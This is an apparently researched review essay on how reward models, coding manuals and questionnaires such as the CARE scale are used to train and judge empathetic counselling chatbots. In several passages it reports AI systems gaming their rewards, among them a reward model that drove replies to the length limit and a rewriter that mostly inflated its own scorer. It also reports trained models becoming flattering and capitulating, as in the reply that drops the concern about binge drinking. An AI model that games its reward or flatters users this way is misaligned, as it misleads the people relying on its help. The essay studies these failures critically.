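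RAPO scores highest in every row, mostly by small margins. The overall ESC-Eval rating barely distinguishes the methods, since almost every trained model scores about 2.00. On EmoHarbor, GPT-5 scored 3.83 without any of this training, so using a stronger model raised the score far more than improving the reward did.

Ye and colleagues also tested how much the simulated reactions contributed by replacing them with rubric scores and keeping the rest of RAPO. Qwen-2.5-7B's average on EmoHarbor fell from 2.27 to 2.18. Nearly all of that drop came from two of the ten dimensions, human-likeness and safety. The ratings closest to understanding the user hardly changed, with empathy going from 2.13 to 2.12 and the appropriateness of responses from 2.18 to 2.16.

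Human judges were somewhat more favourable. Master's students compared replies in 50 support dialogues, preferring full RAPO in 46% of them and the version without reactions in 32%. With so few dialogues, chance could easily produce that gap. The users in the dialogues were also simulated.

### Inferring what the user needs

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, doubt that users can say what kind of empathy they need. Someone may say they like enthusiastic, emotional replies but want calm, practical help when under stress. So they train Echo-N1, an AI companion, without asking users what they want. Its reward model infers a profile of the user from the conversation, then judges whether Echo-N1's reply suits that user better than a reference reply written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The empathy reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and a second judge adds a reward for sounding human.

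This is a fair point about preferences, since people do mispredict what will comfort them, but it is much weaker when applied to accounts of experience. A user who is wrong about which tone they would like can still know that their sister's absence did not relieve them.

Real people help prepare the reward model's training data. For each human-annotated dialogue, a language model analyses the user's situation, preferences and sensitivities, and writes five replies of increasing quality. The person who annotated the dialogue then checks the results. If that person had also played the user, the check would be close to a user's own verdict on a description of themselves. But it happens before the companion is trained, and all later judgments come from the reward model.

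The Echo-N1 team also found that a reward model can predict verdicts well and still be a bad reward for training. They fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a conventional reward model that gives each reply a single score, on the same preferences as their own reward model. WorldPM picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93% for theirs, and in 78% of pairs from less familiar data, compared with 69%. But when they used WorldPM for training, the companion's replies soon grew until they hit the length limit. The better replies in the training data had tended to be longer, and WorldPM had learned to reward length itself. Comparing each reply with a reference delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but did not prevent it. Their own reward model did much better in the same test.

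Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the model it was built from succeeded in none. One model played the user and another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the conversation. The team separated these roles because they thought simulators like RLVER's, which both play the user and score the replies, could be biased. Their test has a weakness too, because Gemini also wrote the reference replies used in training.

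### Which rewards contain a real verdict

The table compares these systems with the 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

| System | Who gives the verdict | What it concerns | How developers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Participants, then a model that predicts their rankings | Agreement with a group statement | Training and choosing statements |
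| Values cards | The person described | What they value | Evaluation |
| General user models | The person described | Inferences about them | Testing confidence scores |
| GPT-4o update | Real users | The whole reply | Reward |
| RLVER | DeepSeek-V3, playing the user | The user's mood | Reward |
| RAPO | DeepSeek-R1, after reading simulated reactions | How well the reply served the user | Reward |
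| Echo-N1 | A trained judge with an inferred profile | Whether the reply beats a reference | Reward |

None of these seven systems rewards a model based on a real person's verdict on a description of their own experience. When people judged descriptions of themselves, researchers used the verdicts for evaluation. The GPT-4o update included real users' verdicts in the reward, but those users judged whole replies. RLVER, RAPO and Echo-N1 use a language model to predict how a person would respond.

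Such a guess can catch some mistakes. If the profile describes the user as hurt, a competent simulator should reject an account that describes them as relieved. But the simulator can only draw on the profile and on what language models have learned about people in general. It could not have discovered a reason that nobody had yet put into words, as Gendlin's angry client did. The simulator may also have the same blind spots as the model in training, since language models can give matching but wrong answers about a person's emotions, as they did with the social media posts. It could then easily approve an account with the same gaps.

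A developer could adapt the method behind the Habermas Machine to train on real verdicts without needing a person to judge every reply. People would write about a situation in their own lives, read several accounts of it and rank them by how well they described the experience, rather than by how much they agreed with them. A reward model trained to predict those rankings could then score replies during training. Its scores would still be guesses, but they would be based on the judgments of people who had lived through the situations described.

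Developers who prefer simulators could at least test them by writing profiles of real people and comparing each simulated verdict with that person's own. The choice of simulator may matter a good deal, but Ye and colleagues list this as an open question because training was too expensive for them to try others.

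## The case for trained observers: motivational interviewing

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) includes an exchange in which a client tells a counsellor, played by a language model, that they don't drink many beers in a row, just five or six over a whole evening. The model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. After further training, the same model replied "That's a good point" and agreed that how the drinking happens matters more than the total. The client would probably prefer the second reply and might well endorse it as an account of their view, but a trained counsellor would notice that the model had dropped the concern the conversation was about.

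People who favour trained observers argue that restating is a skill with a purpose, so its quality depends on what it does for the client as well as on whether the client accepts it. A physiotherapy patient may likewise prefer massage to exercises, but that preference doesn't show which will heal the knee. A client can say whether a restatement fits, but hears only one version. An observer who has studied hundreds of sessions has some basis for comparison and is better placed to notice flattery. Some results, such as whether the client is still smoking a year later, don't depend on anyone's impression of the conversation.

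### Restating with a purpose

For decades, many addiction counsellors confronted their clients by stressing the risks, challenging excuses and giving unsolicited advice. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing as an alternative, on the premise that people are more likely to change when they voice their own reasons than when someone else supplies them. Ambivalent people have reasons both to change and not to, and Ali (2025), in *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, puts about 60% of smokers in this group. If a counsellor argues for quitting, an ambivalent smoker tends to respond by arguing for smoking.

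The counsellor therefore listens for change talk, which is anything the client says in favour of changing, and for its opposite, sustain talk. Change talk may begin with "I'd like to quit" and progress to "I'm throwing these out tonight". To encourage it, the counsellor asks open questions, reflects what the client says, affirms their strengths, and asks permission before giving information. When the client argues against changing, the counsellor should acknowledge their position while keeping the possibility of change open. Chen and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes: confronting the client, and capitulating by dropping the subject to keep them comfortable. The reply about the beers leans towards capitulation.

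Motivational interviewing relies heavily on reflections. *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections* (Brown, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a client who dislikes making other people uncomfortable by smoking. The first two reflections below come from the paper. The third is added here and would fit if the client had also said that smoking relieves stress.

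| Type | What the counsellor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Rephrases what the client said | "You don't enjoy making people feel uncomfortable with your smoking." |
| Complex | Adds a guess at unspoken meaning | "You might be feeling self-conscious about your smoking." |
| Double-sided | Puts both sides of the ambivalence together | "Smoking helps you cope with stress, and you don't like what it does to people around you." |

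Trainers often advise counsellors to end a double-sided reflection on the reason to change. Clients tend to respond to what they heard last, so this order mildly steers them towards change.

A complex reflection is a guess, so the client has to be free to reject it, and a counsellor who never guesses wrong is probably being too cautious. In another example from Brown and colleagues, a client dislikes having to hide their smoking from their family, and the counsellor reflects that they feel guilty and secretive. The client, who hadn't mentioned guilt, might answer, "It isn't guilt, I just can't stand the lectures." The counsellor would learn more from that than from a "yes" to a safe paraphrase.

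This is close to Rogers's "testing understandings", and Miller and Rollnick drew heavily on Rogers. Rogers wanted to find out whether he had understood the client. A motivational interviewer also wants the client to keep talking about change, so the client's verdict is useful mainly because of what the client says next.

### How observers score a session

Observers commonly use two coding manuals. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) is mainly a research tool. Coders divide a transcript into utterances, each expressing one complete thought, and give each utterance a code. The current version has 19 codes for the counsellor, including separate codes for simple and complex reflections, and others for the client's change talk and sustain talk. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) assesses practitioners and has no codes for the client. It has ten codes for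 what the counsellor does and four overall ratings: encouraging change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy.

Two summary figures come up repeatedly in research on AI counsellors:

reflection-to-question ratio = number of reflections / number of questions

share of change talk = change talk / (change talk + sustain talk)

A counsellor who makes 12 reflections and asks 8 questions has a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.5. A very low ratio suggests that the counsellor is interrogating the client. Ali gives 1 to 2 as the recommended range, while *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) lists anything above 1 as proficient and above 2 as expert.

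The ratio is a rough guide to quality. Ali examined 258 demonstration sessions that experts had rated as good or bad, and used the ratio alone to predict the ratings. The predictions were right 70% of the time, but calling every session good would have been right 60% of the time. The share of the counsellor's utterances that were consistent with motivational interviewing was a much better predictor, and was right for 87% of sessions. Observers may be better at recognizing bad practice, such as lecturing, than at telling adequate practice from excellent practice.

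The share of change talk has a different limitation, because coders can't calculate it until someone has chosen the change. A smoker who seeks help has usually chosen to consider quitting, but the user whose sister missed the graduation hasn't chosen anything. "I miss her" is change talk if the goal is reconciliation and sustain talk if the goal is to break off contact. Chen and colleagues say that a counsellor may legitimately pursue a goal because the client chose it, and don't assume that their findings apply to goals imposed by a system. Many conversations in which people ask a chatbot for personal guidance probably have no agreed goal. An observer could still score the chatbot's reflections, but would have no neutral way to score their effect on the user.

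Coding is also slow. For *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), a psychiatrist and a psychologist learned the MITI from its manual and twenty example transcripts. They then practised on three rounds of ten more transcripts, discussing every disagreement, before coding the study's 100 transcripts.

Ali's AutoMISC uses a language model to split each turn into utterances and choose a MISC code for each one. Ali compared the codes from its best version, which used GPT-4.1, with human labels for 821 utterances from ten conversations between smokers and a chatbot.

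| Speaker | Agreement on broad categories | Agreement on detailed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | 82% (6 categories) | 68% (19 codes) |
| Client | 88% (3 categories) | 76% (17 codes) |

AutoMISC matched the human labels for 70% of utterances on the detailed codes. Its average F1 score across the codes was only about 0.4, because it did worse on the rarer ones. Four students produced the human labels after a meeting with expert clinicians to settle their disagreements, so the comparison is not directly with experts. In a separate test, experienced practitioners had labelled the transcripts under a different scheme, and AutoMISC's labels matched theirs on 77% of client turns, with a kappa of 0.51. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

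AutoMISC processes only text, which may not show whether someone who says "I suppose I could quit" is moving toward a decision or ending the conversation. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) describes a system that codes patients' speech directly, and its results suggest that coding is more reliable when it uses both what people say and how they say it.

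### What reflections achieve

According to the theory behind motivational interviewing, the counsellor's technique changes what clients say, which affects what they later do. Molly Magill and colleagues tested this in a 2018 meta-analysis and found that counsellors who used more of the recommended techniques heard more change talk, but also more sustain talk. Clients whose talk leaned further towards change tended to do better afterwards, though the links were weak. Sustain talk was a clearer sign of a bad outcome than change talk was of a good one. The meta-analysis did not find support for a separate causal path through the counsellor's empathy and general attitude.

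These are correlations, and a client who is already close to quitting will probably produce more change talk with any competent counsellor. They still give some support for using trained observers, because what the observers code in a conversation is related to the client's later behaviour.

Ali looked for the same pattern in conversations between 199 smokers and two versions of a chatbot called MIBot. One version wrote its replies from a single prompt, while the other first chose a counselling technique and then wrote a reply that used it. AutoMISC coded the transcripts, and Ali correlated several measures with the change in each smoker's confidence that they could quit, from before the conversation to a week later.

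| Measure | Single-prompt version | Two-stage version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in change talk during the conversation | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of change talk | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Share of recommended counsellor behaviour | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Only the first figure, 0.28, was statistically significant after Ali corrected for the number of tests. The last row is not very informative because nearly all of both chatbots' utterances met the standard, which left almost no variation to study. The ratio did vary, but it was almost unrelated to who gained confidence. On this evidence, a developer who wants an observer's measure would do better to score what the client says than to count the model's reflections.

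Experiments can separate the effect of reflection from everything else a counsellor does. In a 2010 experiment by Harry Weger and colleagues, trained interviewers either paraphrased what students told them or gave simple acknowledgements. Students liked the paraphrasing interviewers more, but they didn't feel better understood or more satisfied with the conversation. This counts against the view that restating what someone said reliably shows understanding. A defender of motivational interviewing could reply that paraphrases are only simple reflections, and that good counsellors do more than paraphrase.

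Evidence on whole treatments is mixed too. Ali cites a meta-analysis of 31 trials with over 9,400 participants, which concluded that motivational interviewing can help people stop smoking. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) notes that motivational interviewing tends to have weaker effects on smoking than on drinking or exercise.

### Training models to an observer's standard

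Between 2022 and 2024, researchers trained small language models to produce reflections, often using an automatic scorer called PAIR (unrelated to the 2026 conversational agent of the same name). Do June Min and colleagues introduced the scorer in 2022 with a dataset of 2,544 short exchanges, each containing a client's statement and a counsellor's response. The responses included 636 complex reflections, 318 simple reflections and 1,590 non-reflections. PAIR gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and was trained to rank complex reflections above simple ones and simple ones above non-reflections.

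This ranking rewards a model for going beyond the client's words, but the scorer can't observe what the client feels. The wrong account of the graduation, in which the user was relieved that the sister stayed away, has the form of a complex reflection, so it could easily outscore an accurate paraphrase.

The first of these systems, VERVE, rewrites a trainee counsellor's poor response as a reflection. It masks the words that seem to make the response unreflective, then fills in the gaps. If the PAIR score is still low, it masks more words and tries again. In an example from *VERVE* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2023), a trainee asks a client who is struggling to lose weight whether they are sure they've given up all unhealthy food. VERVE turns this into a statement that the client has given it up and is sure dieting doesn't work for them. The rewrite has the form of a reflection, but it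 replaces a question with two assertions about the client. VERVE raised PAIR scores by 80 percentage points on average, compared with 45 for the best rival system. But the same kind of scorer both guided the rewriting and graded it, so this mostly shows that VERVE was good at raising that scorer's ratings.

Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) then used reinforcement learning in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, combining three rewards: the PAIR score, fluency, and coherence with what the client had said. During training, their method, DynaOpt, periodically increased the weight of one reward or left all the weights unchanged, and it learned which choices tended to improve the model's overall performance.

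DynaOpt's reflections averaged about 74 out of 100 on PAIR, compared with 69 for a model that gave the three rewards equal weight. Two experts in motivational interviewing then rated a sample of reflections on a scale that, converted to run from 0 to 100, gave 50 for a simple reflection and 100 for a complex one. DynaOpt averaged 32 and the equal-weight model 28. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but an average of 32 means that many of the outputs weren't reflections in the experts' view. PAIR ranked the methods in roughly the same order as the experts, so it was more useful for comparing models than for judging whether any was good enough.

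In one example, a teenager wrote that they were tired of their parents refusing to get the family into therapy. A model trained with an older method replied that the parents were fed up with a lack of action from the teenager's side of the family. The reply sounds like a reflection, but it reverses who is frustrated with whom, which the teenager would have spotted at once.

Brown and colleagues took a simpler approach and trained small models to imitate a large one. They prompted GPT-4 to write reflections on smokers' answers, then fine-tuned models from the much older GPT-2 family on the results. Among the models trained to write complex reflections, GPT-4 judged that the smallest met the standards of motivational interviewing 83% of the time and the largest 90%. Human reviewers gave similar figures of 85% and 92%, though they judged only 61 reflections from each model and had studied motivational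 interviewing but were not clinicians. All of GPT-4's own reflections passed. Large models have since had little trouble producing something that counts as a reflection.

More recently, Yang and colleagues studied whether a model can choose the right response throughout a whole session. They trained a small model, MIThinker, to write a note before each reply on the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust in the counsellor, and to recommend a technique. A larger model then writes the reply to the client. They rewarded MIThinker for covering every part of the note, matching notes that GPT-4o had inferred from real counsellors' responses, and reasoning coherently.

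With GPT-4o writing the replies, MIThinker raised the reflection-to-question ratio from 0.28 to 1.17, which is inside the recommended range. The share of simulated clients who became motivated to change rose from 32% to 47%, but a rival system called CAMI motivated 53% of the same clients with a ratio of only 0.76. Although MIThinker increased the ratio fourfold, its average empathy rating rose only from 2.94 to 3.11 out of 5, while human counsellors in good demonstration sessions got 4.19. GPT-4o played the clients and gave the empathy ratings, so a test with real people could produce quite different results.

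Chen and colleagues tested what happens when training targets a single mistake. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In one version, every rejected reply was confrontational. They then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's on how well they kept the client's goal in view and how well they respected the client's position and autonomy. If training had changed nothing, the trained model would win half the comparisons on each measure.

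For Qwen3-8B, the trained model won 61% of the comparisons on respect but only 40% on keeping the goal in view. Two other models also got worse at keeping the goal in view, and one of them had no measurable gain in respect. Instructing the original Qwen model to roll with resistance worked better. It won 81% on respect and 45% on the goal, which is close enough to 50% that the shortfall could be chance. Training on what observers dislike can therefore create its own kind of agreeableness, as the reply about the beers shows.

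The study also gives a reason to doubt the observers. Three people with two years of counselling training scored a sample of the replies. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.42 on respect but only 0.13, barely better than chance, on keeping the goal in view. One gave pushy replies high marks for persistence. Two automated judges agreed with each other far more, but the study of social media posts found that agreement between models doesn't make them right. Observers are probably more dependable when they judge whole sessions, since the automated scores for respect clearly separated sessions that experts had rated good from those rated bad. But training on individual replies requires a judgement of each reply, and trained people agree least on those judgements.

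### When a correct reply feels hollow

A counsellor can meet every requirement in the manual and still fail to engage the client. Suppose a chatbot answers each message about the sister with a well-formed reflection, never gives unwanted advice and asks few questions. A coder would find no fault with it, but the user might find the replies impersonal.

MIBot provides some evidence that this happens. Both versions followed the principles of motivational interviewing in 99% of their utterances. The two-stage version had a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.7, well within the recommended range, while the single-prompt version fell just short at 0.9. Yet smokers gave the two-stage version a lower average score on the CARE scale, 36 out of 50 compared with 42 for the single-prompt version. Ali suspects that choosing a technique first made its replies less natural. The participants weren't randomly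 assigned to the versions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

Defenders of the manuals reply that the counts were never meant to be used alone, which is why the MITI also includes an overall rating of empathy. They also argue that clients come to change something, and a conversation can help them do so without feeling especially warm. Smokers gained about as much confidence from the version of MIBot they rated lower as from the one they rated higher.

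Both replies are reasonable when a supervisor is assessing a human counsellor, but weaker when a developer is training a model, because countable behaviours are much easier to turn into a reward than an overall impression. A model rewarded for its ratio of reflections to questions could raise it by asking fewer questions, including ones it needed to ask. If the client's experience matters to the result, as Miller and Rollnick's emphasis on partnership and acceptance implies, an observer who ignores it misses part of what they are supposed to assess.

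### Motivational and confrontational chatbots compared

A study by He and colleagues tested how much counselling style affects users and their plans. They randomly assigned 229 smokers, mostly young and only lightly dependent on nicotine, to one of two scripted chatbots, both named Roby. The motivational Roby reflected what people said, asked permission before giving information and drew out their own reasons for quitting. The confrontational Roby challenged their excuses with facts about smoking and gave direct advice. Each participant had two short sessions, then answered questions about the chatbot and about smoking.

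| Measure after the second session | Motivational | Confrontational |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (out of 5) | 3.59 | 2.94 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.85 | 3.41 |
| Working relationship (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.22 |
| Engagement (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.14 |
| Belief that they could resist smoking (out of 5) | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Intention to quit (out of 10) | 6.26 | 5.91 |

The motivational chatbot did clearly better overall, but almost all of the difference came from how people felt about the conversation. A developer choosing between the chatbots on perceived empathy would have seen a large gap, even though they differed only slightly in their effect on intention to quit, which they were built to change.

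An exploratory analysis favored the motivational style. Between the end of the first session and the end of the second, intention to quit rose by 0.55 points with the motivational chatbot and by 0.22 with the confrontational one, a statistically significant difference. He and colleagues had not planned this test in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The motivational style most likely has a modest advantage in changing intentions and a much larger one in making people feel well treated.

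The trial can't show how much of either advantage came from reflections, since the chatbots also differed in their advice, tone and use of facts. It also measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, and many smokers don't follow through on an intention to quit.

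## Measuring whether people feel understood: the CARE scale and its successors

The two versions of Roby differed mainly in how smokers felt about the conversation, which He and colleagues measured with questionnaires. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and requires no trained coder, so it is a tempting way to evaluate or even train a chatbot. It measures perceived understanding, usually mixed with several other things.

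Medical researchers have long used questionnaires to find out how patients experience their doctors. Stewart Mercer and colleagues at the universities of Glasgow and Edinburgh published one of the best known, the CARE scale, in 2004, and researchers now give it to people who have talked to chatbots.

### Ten questions about a consultation

*The CARE Measure* (Mercer, 2004) sets out the form and its scoring rules. Patients rate how good the doctor was at ten things, from "poor" (1 point) to "excellent" (5 points), so totals run from 10 to 50. If a patient ticks "does not apply" or leaves an item blank, the scorer fills the gap with the average of the patient's other answers. The scorer discards forms with more than two missing or "does not apply" answers.

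Mercer doesn't group the items, but they fall roughly into four kinds.

| What the items concern | Items | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Being understood | Fully understanding your concerns | 5 |
| Attention and room to talk | Letting you tell your "story"; really listening; being interested in you as a whole person | 15 |
| Warmth | Making you feel at ease; showing care and compassion; being positive | 15 |
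| Information and planning | Explaining things clearly; helping you to take control; making a plan of action with you | 15 |

Only one item is directly about being understood, described on the form as the doctor "communicating that he/she had accurately understood your concerns". A doctor could get "poor" on that item and "excellent" on the other nine and still score 46, so the total doesn't show whether an account of someone's experience is right. The user whose sister missed the graduation might give the flattering chatbot high marks for warmth whether or not its account was right. She might also decide that explanations, taking control and plans of action didn't apply to her conversation, and the scorer would then have to discard her form.

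To validate the scale, Mercer and colleagues compared it with older empathy questionnaires, including part of the Barrett–Lennard inventory that RLVER later used to check its emotion score. The scores correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the questionnaires measure much the same thing. But all of them rely on the patient's impression, so the correlation can't show that the doctors understood their patients.

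Mercer, McConnachie and colleagues (2005), in *Relevance and practical use of the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure*, found that average scores did not depend on patients' gender, deprivation, emotional distress or reason for the visit, and that a reliable estimate for one doctor requires about 50 completed forms. A developer can easily collect 50 ratings of a chatbot, but training requires a score for each conversation or reply, and one person's total is an unreliable basis for that score.

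Using only the item on understanding makes sense if patients answer it separately from the other items. *Perceived Relational Empathy and Resilience in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation in answers to the Italian version, so patients who rate a doctor highly on one item tend to do so on nearly all of them. Doctors who are good at one of these things may also be good at the others, or patients may form one overall impression that influences every answer. By contrast, Hanževački, Jakovina and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and validity of the Croatian version of Consultation and Relational Empathy*, found two components in the answers of 568 patients, which together explained only 44% of the variation. I expect the understanding item to be more informative than the total score, but not nearly as specific as its wording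 suggests.

CARE scores also cluster near the maximum of 50. Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*, gave the form to patients of 17 nurses in Scottish general practices. The nurses averaged 46, and 48% of the scores were 50, according to Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*. When nearly half the patients give full marks, the scale can't separate a good consultation from an outstanding one. It would also be a poor reward for group-relative methods, because a model would learn nothing from four replies that all scored 50.

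### What a high score predicts

The best reason to care about perceived understanding is its association with better results in therapy. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Robert Elliott and colleagues pooled 82 samples with more than 6,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and client outcomes. Empathy thus accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes, a respectable figure for psychotherapy research.

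Elliott and colleagues compared empathy ratings by clients, observers and therapists with tests of empathic accuracy, in which a therapist might predict how a client would describe themselves. All three kinds of rating predicted outcomes better than the tests did. Nyman, Noromies and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, describe the research as favouring clients' ratings over observers' and therapists' ratings. That claim is stronger than the comparison with accuracy tests supports.

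The weak results for accuracy are a problem for anyone who thinks a model should above all understand the user accurately. Clients may benefit more from feeling understood than from being understood. But predicting a client's answers to a questionnaire is a rather artificial test, and a therapist could fail it while following the client well in the session. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears, because clients who are getting better may credit their therapist.

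David Rakel and colleagues used the CARE scale to study the common cold. They randomly assigned patients to an ordinary visit or one in which the doctor made a point of being empathetic, then had them record their symptoms twice a day. In a 2009 paper on 350 patients, the 84 who gave their doctor a perfect score had colds lasting 7.1 days on average, compared with 8.0 for everyone else. In a 2011 paper on a trial of 719 patients, some of whom saw no doctor, the figures were 5.9 and 7.0 days. Patients who gave perfect scores also had a larger change in an immune marker in their nasal fluid, which is harder to explain by happier patients reporting milder symptoms.

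These figures don't establish that empathy shortens colds by a day, because they compare patients by the scores they gave, not by random assignment. In the 2009 paper, patients who gave perfect scores were older and less educated, and they may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Grouping a score of 49 with a score of 20 is also a crude way to use the scale. Even if the visits did shorten the colds, a CARE total couldn't show whether the cause was feeling understood, reassurance or a clear explanation.

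### The MIBot trials

A University of Toronto group has published CARE scores for six versions of MIBot, its chatbot for smokers. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes the first four, which asked five scripted questions, beginning with what the smoker liked most about smoking. Version 4.7 answered each reply with a thank-you, while the next three used GPT-2 XL to write reflections. Versions 6.3A, which had a single prompt, and 6.3B, which had two stages, used GPT-4o for the whole conversation.

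The researchers recruited and paid smokers online. The smokers rated their confidence that they could quit, from 0 to 10, before the conversation, just after it and a week later. They filled in the CARE form straight after the conversation.

| Version | Smokers | How it responded | CARE score | Rise in confidence after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 52 | Thanked the smoker | 31.5 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | 98 | Early reflections | 33.1 | 1.2 |
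| 5.1 | 99 | Improved reflections | 35.3 | 1.3 |
| 5.2 | 100 | Improved reflections and more follow-up | 36.2 | 1.3 |
| 6.3A | 106 | Free conversation from a single prompt | 42 | 1.7 |
| 6.3B | 93 | Free conversation, technique chosen first | 36 | 1.7 |

Nothing in version 4.7's replies reflected what the smokers had written, yet it averaged more than 3 points per item, which is better than "good". A chatbot can apparently get most of a CARE score by asking sensible questions and responding politely to the answers.

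Adding reflections raised the CARE score by less than 5 points. In a small test, about a quarter of version 5.0's reflections failed the standards of motivational interviewing. In the team's experience, the most common error was misstating what the person clearly meant, for instance by implying that someone who wanted to quit wanted to keep smoking. Version 5.0 did not score significantly higher than the version without reflections, but version 5.1, which had better training data and a filter for poor reflections, did. So the scale probably picks up a little of the difference between good and bad accounts.

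Most of these early versions also included the question "Did that make sense?" after each reflection, and participants could type a correction. This is closer to endorsement than anything on the CARE form, but "Is that right?" would have been a better question, because a reflection can make sense and still be wrong about the person.

The two later versions show that a chatbot can score higher on perceived empathy without producing better results. Ali reports that confidence rose in 73% of the smokers who used 6.3B, which had the lower CARE score, compared with 61% of those who used 6.3A. However, smokers who used 6.3A came to see quitting as slightly more important, by 0.5 points out of 10, and those who used 6.3B did not. A developer who chose 6.3A for its higher CARE score would have had a more pleasant chatbot but no improvement on the main outcome.

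None of this shows what caused what. Brown and colleagues did not randomly assign smokers to the six versions, and they had no control group. They selected mainly smokers who had rated their confidence at 5 or below, and people who give a low rating one day tend to give a somewhat higher one the next time, whatever happens in between. This tendency surely explains some of the 1.7-point rise. Confidence rose by a full point even among smokers whose chatbot only thanked them, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions 4.7 and 5.2.

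The individual items explain some of the scores. Version 6.3A did worst on making a plan of action, which surprised Ali and colleagues because its prompt covered planning. But the prompt also told it to keep the pace slow and not rush into planning, which is a principle of motivational interviewing, and the conversations typically lasted about 19 minutes. Following that principle lowered its score on this item. When the researchers asked participants for three words to describe the chatbot, 24 chose "understanding", the most common answer. Version 6.3B scored below even the scripted version 5.2 on putting people at ease, letting them tell their story and really listening.

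#### Better or worse than a person?

The chatbot's version 6.3A scored 42, which the published paper describes as "lower than typical human counsellors" and Ali's thesis as "higher than typical human counsellors". The descriptions differ because the paper compares the score with the 46 that Bikker and colleagues found for nurses, while the thesis compares it with an average of 40 from a meta-analysis of 64 studies of healthcare practitioners.

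Neither benchmark is a good match. Brown and colleagues describe the nurses' score as coming from conversations about quitting smoking, but Bikker and colleagues studied routine consultations in general practice. Those patients had come to a nurse with a health concern, whereas the smokers were paid volunteers typing to a machine. Researchers would need to randomly assign smokers to MIBot or a counsellor, preferably with both communicating by text, to find out which seems more empathetic. Until someone does that, I don't think the comparison with humans is strong evidence either way.

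The scoring may differ too. Ali and colleagues say that each item ran from 0 to 5, whereas Mercer's run from 1 to 5. If the zero stood for "does not apply", scores could be much lower. For example, a smoker might answer "very good" to eight items and say that the two on taking control and planning don't apply. Mercer's rules replace each "does not apply" with the average of the other answers, which gives a total of 40. Counting them as zeros gives 32, and that 8-point difference is bigger than the gap between 6.3A and either human benchmark.

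### Questionnaires written for machines

CARE's items are about doctors, and some make little sense for a chatbot. In 2024, Matthias Schmidmaier and colleagues published an alternative, the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale. Six of its ten statements concern emotional responsiveness, such as whether the system sympathized with the user. The other four concern understanding and trust, and three of them are about whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Developers can score these four separately, and that score is a better guide to perceived understanding than a CARE total. However, the fourth statement is about trusting the system, and people can trust a system that has misunderstood them.

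Both questionnaires give one score for a whole conversation. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, had users rate every reply. They recruited employees of a large technology company and assigned them at random to one of four chatbots, which ran on models that are now very dated, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The employees brought real problems from their work and lives. After each conversation they went back through the chatbot's replies and rated each one from 1 to 5 for empathy overall and on seven dimensions:

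- understanding the user's emotions
- understanding the user's perspective, including their goals and intentions
- responding appropriately
- showing concern and a wish to help
- showing interest
- taking the user's circumstances into account
- remembering earlier conversations

The second dimension comes close to measuring whether an account is right, and it was among the dimensions participants valued most. Conversations with a single reply rated "poor" also received much lower overall ratings. This is encouraging because it suggests that people notice when one reply goes wrong and don't just average it with the others.

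But the ratings again cluster near the top of the scale. When Suh and colleagues averaged each conversation's ratings across all seven dimensions, 604 of the 672 conversations came out as "good" or "very good". Some of this may reflect who stayed in the study, since people who felt their chatbot didn't understand them had an obvious reason to stop. Of the 151 people who submitted at least one conversation, 109 completed five conversations and the final survey, and the researchers analysed only those 109.

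Suh and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to read the conversations and predict the users' ratings on the five-point scale. It was right 49% of the time. A program that always answered "very good" would have been right 47% of the time, because users gave that rating to 314 of the 672 conversations. GPT-4o ranked the conversations somewhat better than chance, with a correlation of 0.37. A current model would probably do better, but participants' comments showed that their ratings often depended on expectations they had never expressed in the conversation. No reader could have found those expectations in the transcript, and a reward model would have the same difficulty.

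#### Feeling heard in an emergency department

Patients can sometimes rate a machine and a doctor on the same question. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice system called ED GOAL-AI with 55 older patients in an American emergency department. Doctors there often have to make urgent decisions without knowing what a patient would want. The system asks five questions, such as "What does a good day look like for you?", and acknowledges each answer before moving on. The conversations averaged about four and a half minutes.

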